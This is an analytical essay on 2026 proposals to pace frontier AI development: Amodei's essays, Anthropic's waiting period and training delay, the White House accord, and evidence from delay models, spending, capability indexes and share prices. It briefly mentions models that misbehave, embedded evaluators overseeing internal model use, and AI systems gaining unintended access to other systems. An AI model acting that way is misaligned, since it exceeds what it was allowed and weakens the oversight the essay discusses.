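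He did not support the pause proposed in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought researchers could have done little with the extra time. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He now believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

The essay proposed three steps:

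1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, roughly the same access as employees. These embedded evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
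3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while the United States keeps its export controls on China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators are essential to any limit on how a company uses its own models, because outsiders can't see that use. But their employee-like access helps the public only if they can publish what they find, and Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish.

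In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) recalls that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed the September essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax.

#### From proposals to delays

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block the training or use of models that had become more capable without becoming safer.

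The most novel proposal was to require a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It may still use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

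Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. He said the company would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values.

Some of the other steps redirect effort rather than delay it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved.

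#### Leading the field and speeding it up

Amodei has long defended a strategy he calls the Race to the Top, in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them. For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. This works best if Anthropic is the leading company, but Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

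Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this admission weakens the whole strategy. He argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to become safer and to build superintelligence sooner, and that its standards are too low to make that worthwhile. He points out that a company can also influence its rivals' safety practices from second place, as Amodei accepts.

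Neither of them measures how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals. The rivals would have competed with each other in any case, and safety practices probably spread more slowly than commercial ones. But the admission shows that a company can send a stronger signal than a regulator. Competitors learn much more from a new model than from a rule, because the model is proof that a certain level of capability is possible and that customers will pay for it.

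Others doubt Anthropic's sincerity. When the company proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

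Amodei's second essay is harder to dismiss as talk, because moving senior researchers and postponing a training run are sacrifices. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend those weeks refining them anyway. Amodei's account suggests otherwise, but only someone with access to the company's earlier plans could check.

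### How much delay a waiting period would cause

A 60-day wait can delay AI progress by more than 60 days. During the wait, researchers work with an older model, so they make slower progress on the next one, which then has to wait as well. The effect is strongest when AI does most of the research.

If AI does all of the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the capability *C* of the model in use, then *C* grows at a rate *r* when new models can be used immediately. With a wait of length *d* before each model can be used, growth at time *t* depends on *C*(*t* − *d*), the capability of the model from *d* earlier. Growth then settles at a lower rate *s*, where *s* = *r* × e^(−*sd*).

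| Time for capability to double without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months | 13.9 months |
| 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.2 months | 4.7 months |

A 60-day wait lengthens a 12-month doubling time by about 11% and a 3-month doubling time by nearly 40%. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which limits the speed of a nuclear reaction. The comparison fits because the wait has little effect until progress becomes very fast.

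Real research also needs chips and people, so more detailed models give a better estimate of the delay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the group's latest model of how AI might advance to superintelligence, so its results are not independent of Lifland's.

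| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automated (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that companies keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also assumes that a 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

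Gould and Bostock point out that even the generous estimates fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland would go much further. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He also prefers limits on the compute companies use for research.

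#### The six-week training delay

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model predicts that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. These claims are compatible because six weeks can decide which company leads, even if it barely delays dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's researchers will keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the training run that starts in January will use those improvements, creating a small overhang that recovers most of the lost time.

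Also, a delay at one company slows the frontier only if that company is ahead. If Anthropic leads by two weeks and stops for six, a rival takes the lead after two weeks. In November, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were roughly tied, so Anthropic's delay could leave the public frontier almost unchanged unless it persuaded other companies to wait too. Amodei wants a law mainly because one company's delay could have so little effect.

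### The White House accord

On 29 September, between the two essays, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which Trump called "morally binding". It asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the accord covers protections against AI systems unintentionally gaining access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

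The accord contains no compute threshold, waiting period or fine, and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only a start.

The accord could still slow companies a little if they hired auditors or delayed a model because an evaluator objected. Amodei thinks it encouraged embedded evaluators across the industry. But a company could ignore the terms without breaking the law, so any slowdown depends on whether companies choose to comply.

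Trump promoted AI much more concretely on the same day. He supported building data centres quickly despite local opposition, and promised that technology companies would benefit nearby communities. He also launched an AI-powered website for federal services, said he would not "stifle" the technology, and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

By telling the whole government to call AI "superintelligence", the president sent a very clear signal of its importance, but he was promoting AI, not restricting it. If investment rises because of the events of 29 September, the support for data centres is a more likely cause than the voluntary safety agreement. Data centres can't open without electricity and building permission, while investors hardly needed the agreement to know that AI mattered.

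The day before the companies signed the accord, Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares to the public, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The companies must have prepared the prospectus and the fundraising before the meeting at the White House.

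### Spending, valuations and capabilities

The main events of 2026 came close together, so it is easy to find a restriction shortly before any large investment or new model.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction or commitment | Investment or capability |
|---|---|---|
| June | Order on early access to models; Anthropic withdraws two models | |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | |
| 28–29 September | White House accord | Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's fundraising plans become public |
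| 9 November | | Claude Fable 5.2 sets a capability record |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic's shares rise by 15.86% |

By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $740 billion or so at most in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That is about 80% more than their 2025 total, which Tom's Hardware puts at about $410 billion. Chips' performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so the same mix of purchases would buy about 2.7 times as much compute as in 2025.

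Large companies set most of their annual budgets long before they spend the money, and a big data centre takes well over a year to plan and build. The Stargate plan, for example, came almost a year and a half before the June order. The 2026 restrictions can therefore explain at most a small part of that year's spending. They could affect budgets for 2027 and later, but Trump's support for data centres would be an obvious alternative explanation for any change.

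Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. The sale shows that neither the June withdrawal nor Amodei's call for slower progress scared investors away, but not that either attracted them, because revenue of $81 billion a year, still growing quickly, would attract investors anyway.

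#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024 when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The model scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI noted that this was above the earlier trend. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2's score.

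If the year's restrictions had seriously held back American AI, the best scores on the index would have fallen below the trend. They didn't, which is evidence against a strong friction effect. But the index can't detect a small delay. At 14 points a year, a 19-day delay would lower the best score by about 0.7 points, and a six-week delay by about 1.6. A single release raised the record by more than that.

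The index doesn't support a signal effect either. Fable 5.2 came out less than six weeks after the accord, too soon for new investment to have paid for the chips, training and testing it needed. Even money that arrived just after the June order would have had only five months. OpenAI must have been working on GPT-6.2 Astra for months, so it can't have been a response to Fable 5.2.

The index also measures only models that companies let others test, so it misses a company's best model if the company holds it back. The eventual release can then look like a sudden jump even if the company's progress was steady. Anthropic's pause on general releases could have this effect in 2027. It would then be hard to tell from a flat score followed by a large rise whether research had slowed, unless embedded evaluators published what the company's internal models could do during the pause.

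### A rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November, shortly after Amodei's second essay appeared, and closed up 15.86% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value on the day it announced a delay, which could suggest that slowing down attracts investors.

The shares had already risen 10.98% on the previous trading day, Friday 27 November, when there was no such announcement (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026).

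| Trading day | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +10.98% | +2.31% | 8.7 points |
| Monday 30 November | +15.86% | +1.45% | 14.4 points |

Economists normally judge whether an announcement moved a share price by comparing that day's change with the share's usual daily changes over several months. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only seven days, counting 30 November, which was too short a time to show what was usual. They had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before, and part of Monday's rise may have continued a recovery already under way.

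There were also rumours, reported by 金融界, that Anthropic's November revenue was better than expected. The outlet cited an analyst's forecast that revenue had grown by about 10% in a month, a rate that would triple it in a year. Investors were paying about 16 times Anthropic's annualised revenue, which makes sense only if they expect rapid growth, so news about growth could easily have moved the shares. Nolan mentions another rumour, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed it, and some experts thought it overblown.

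The essay was public before the market opened, and the shares were up 8.85% about 15 minutes after the opening. They rose about another 6% before the close. Investors may have needed time to digest a long essay, but they could also have been reacting to the rumours or to the general rise in technology shares.

Even if the essay did cause the rise, investors may have reacted to it for several reasons. They might have been relieved that the delay was shorter than they expected. They might have thought that tighter security would prevent an expensive accident, or that the proposed law would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. Or they might have inferred that a model worth delaying must be very powerful. Only this last explanation resembles the signal effect.

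A share price also reflects the profits investors expect from one company, not how fast AI is progressing. A law that kept competitors out could make Anthropic more valuable while slowing the whole industry. When one investor buys shares from another, the company receives nothing, so the $190 billion gave Anthropic no money to spend on chips. The higher price could still help it raise money more cheaply later.

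Better evidence would come from several pacing announcements by different companies, on days without other important news. If such announcements attract money to AI, the shares of chipmakers and rival developers should also rise more than the market, and companies should raise their investment plans afterwards. Chip shares rose on 30 November, but they had also risen on the Friday before.

### AI-assisted research and existing plans

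Amodei attributes AI's faster progress in 2026 to AI increasingly helping to build AI, which could explain the speedup if the restrictions did not. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier, and that AI models wrote 80% of the company's code. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind also credited self-improvement for recent gains in its Gemini models.

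An eightfold increase in code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, because engineers can write more code without having better ideas, and they still have to wait for experiments to run. But most of the increase came before the June order, so the order can't have started it.

The companies also had more chips for research. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up to these chips, whereas Amodei calls AI the main cause. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how much compute Anthropic gave its researchers. Both proposed causes were present before the 2026 restrictions, when companies were already giving more research work to AI and using chips they had planned to buy.

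The two causes also reinforce each other. AI agents need chips to run on, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. A company in this position can speed up for a year without new money that depends on regulation.

Regulated and unregulated companies are difficult to compare in the United States because the June order and the accord concerned nearly all the leading developers at once. The June directive allows a more promising comparison because it singled out Anthropic. If the directive had seriously slowed Anthropic, the company should have fallen behind OpenAI during the autumn, but in November it released a model that set a record and that OpenAI only roughly matched. This comparison can rule out a large lasting effect but not a small one, because it covers only two companies and OpenAI had also limited a release in the summer.

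The waiting period could provide a cleaner test in 2027 if Anthropic keeps to it and its rivals do not adopt it. Lifland's estimates imply that 14 days would have little effect at first and more as AI takes over research. By then, Anthropic may have lengthened or abandoned the wait, and Congress may have imposed one on everybody. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Companies might also rush to finish their largest training runs before a law took effect.
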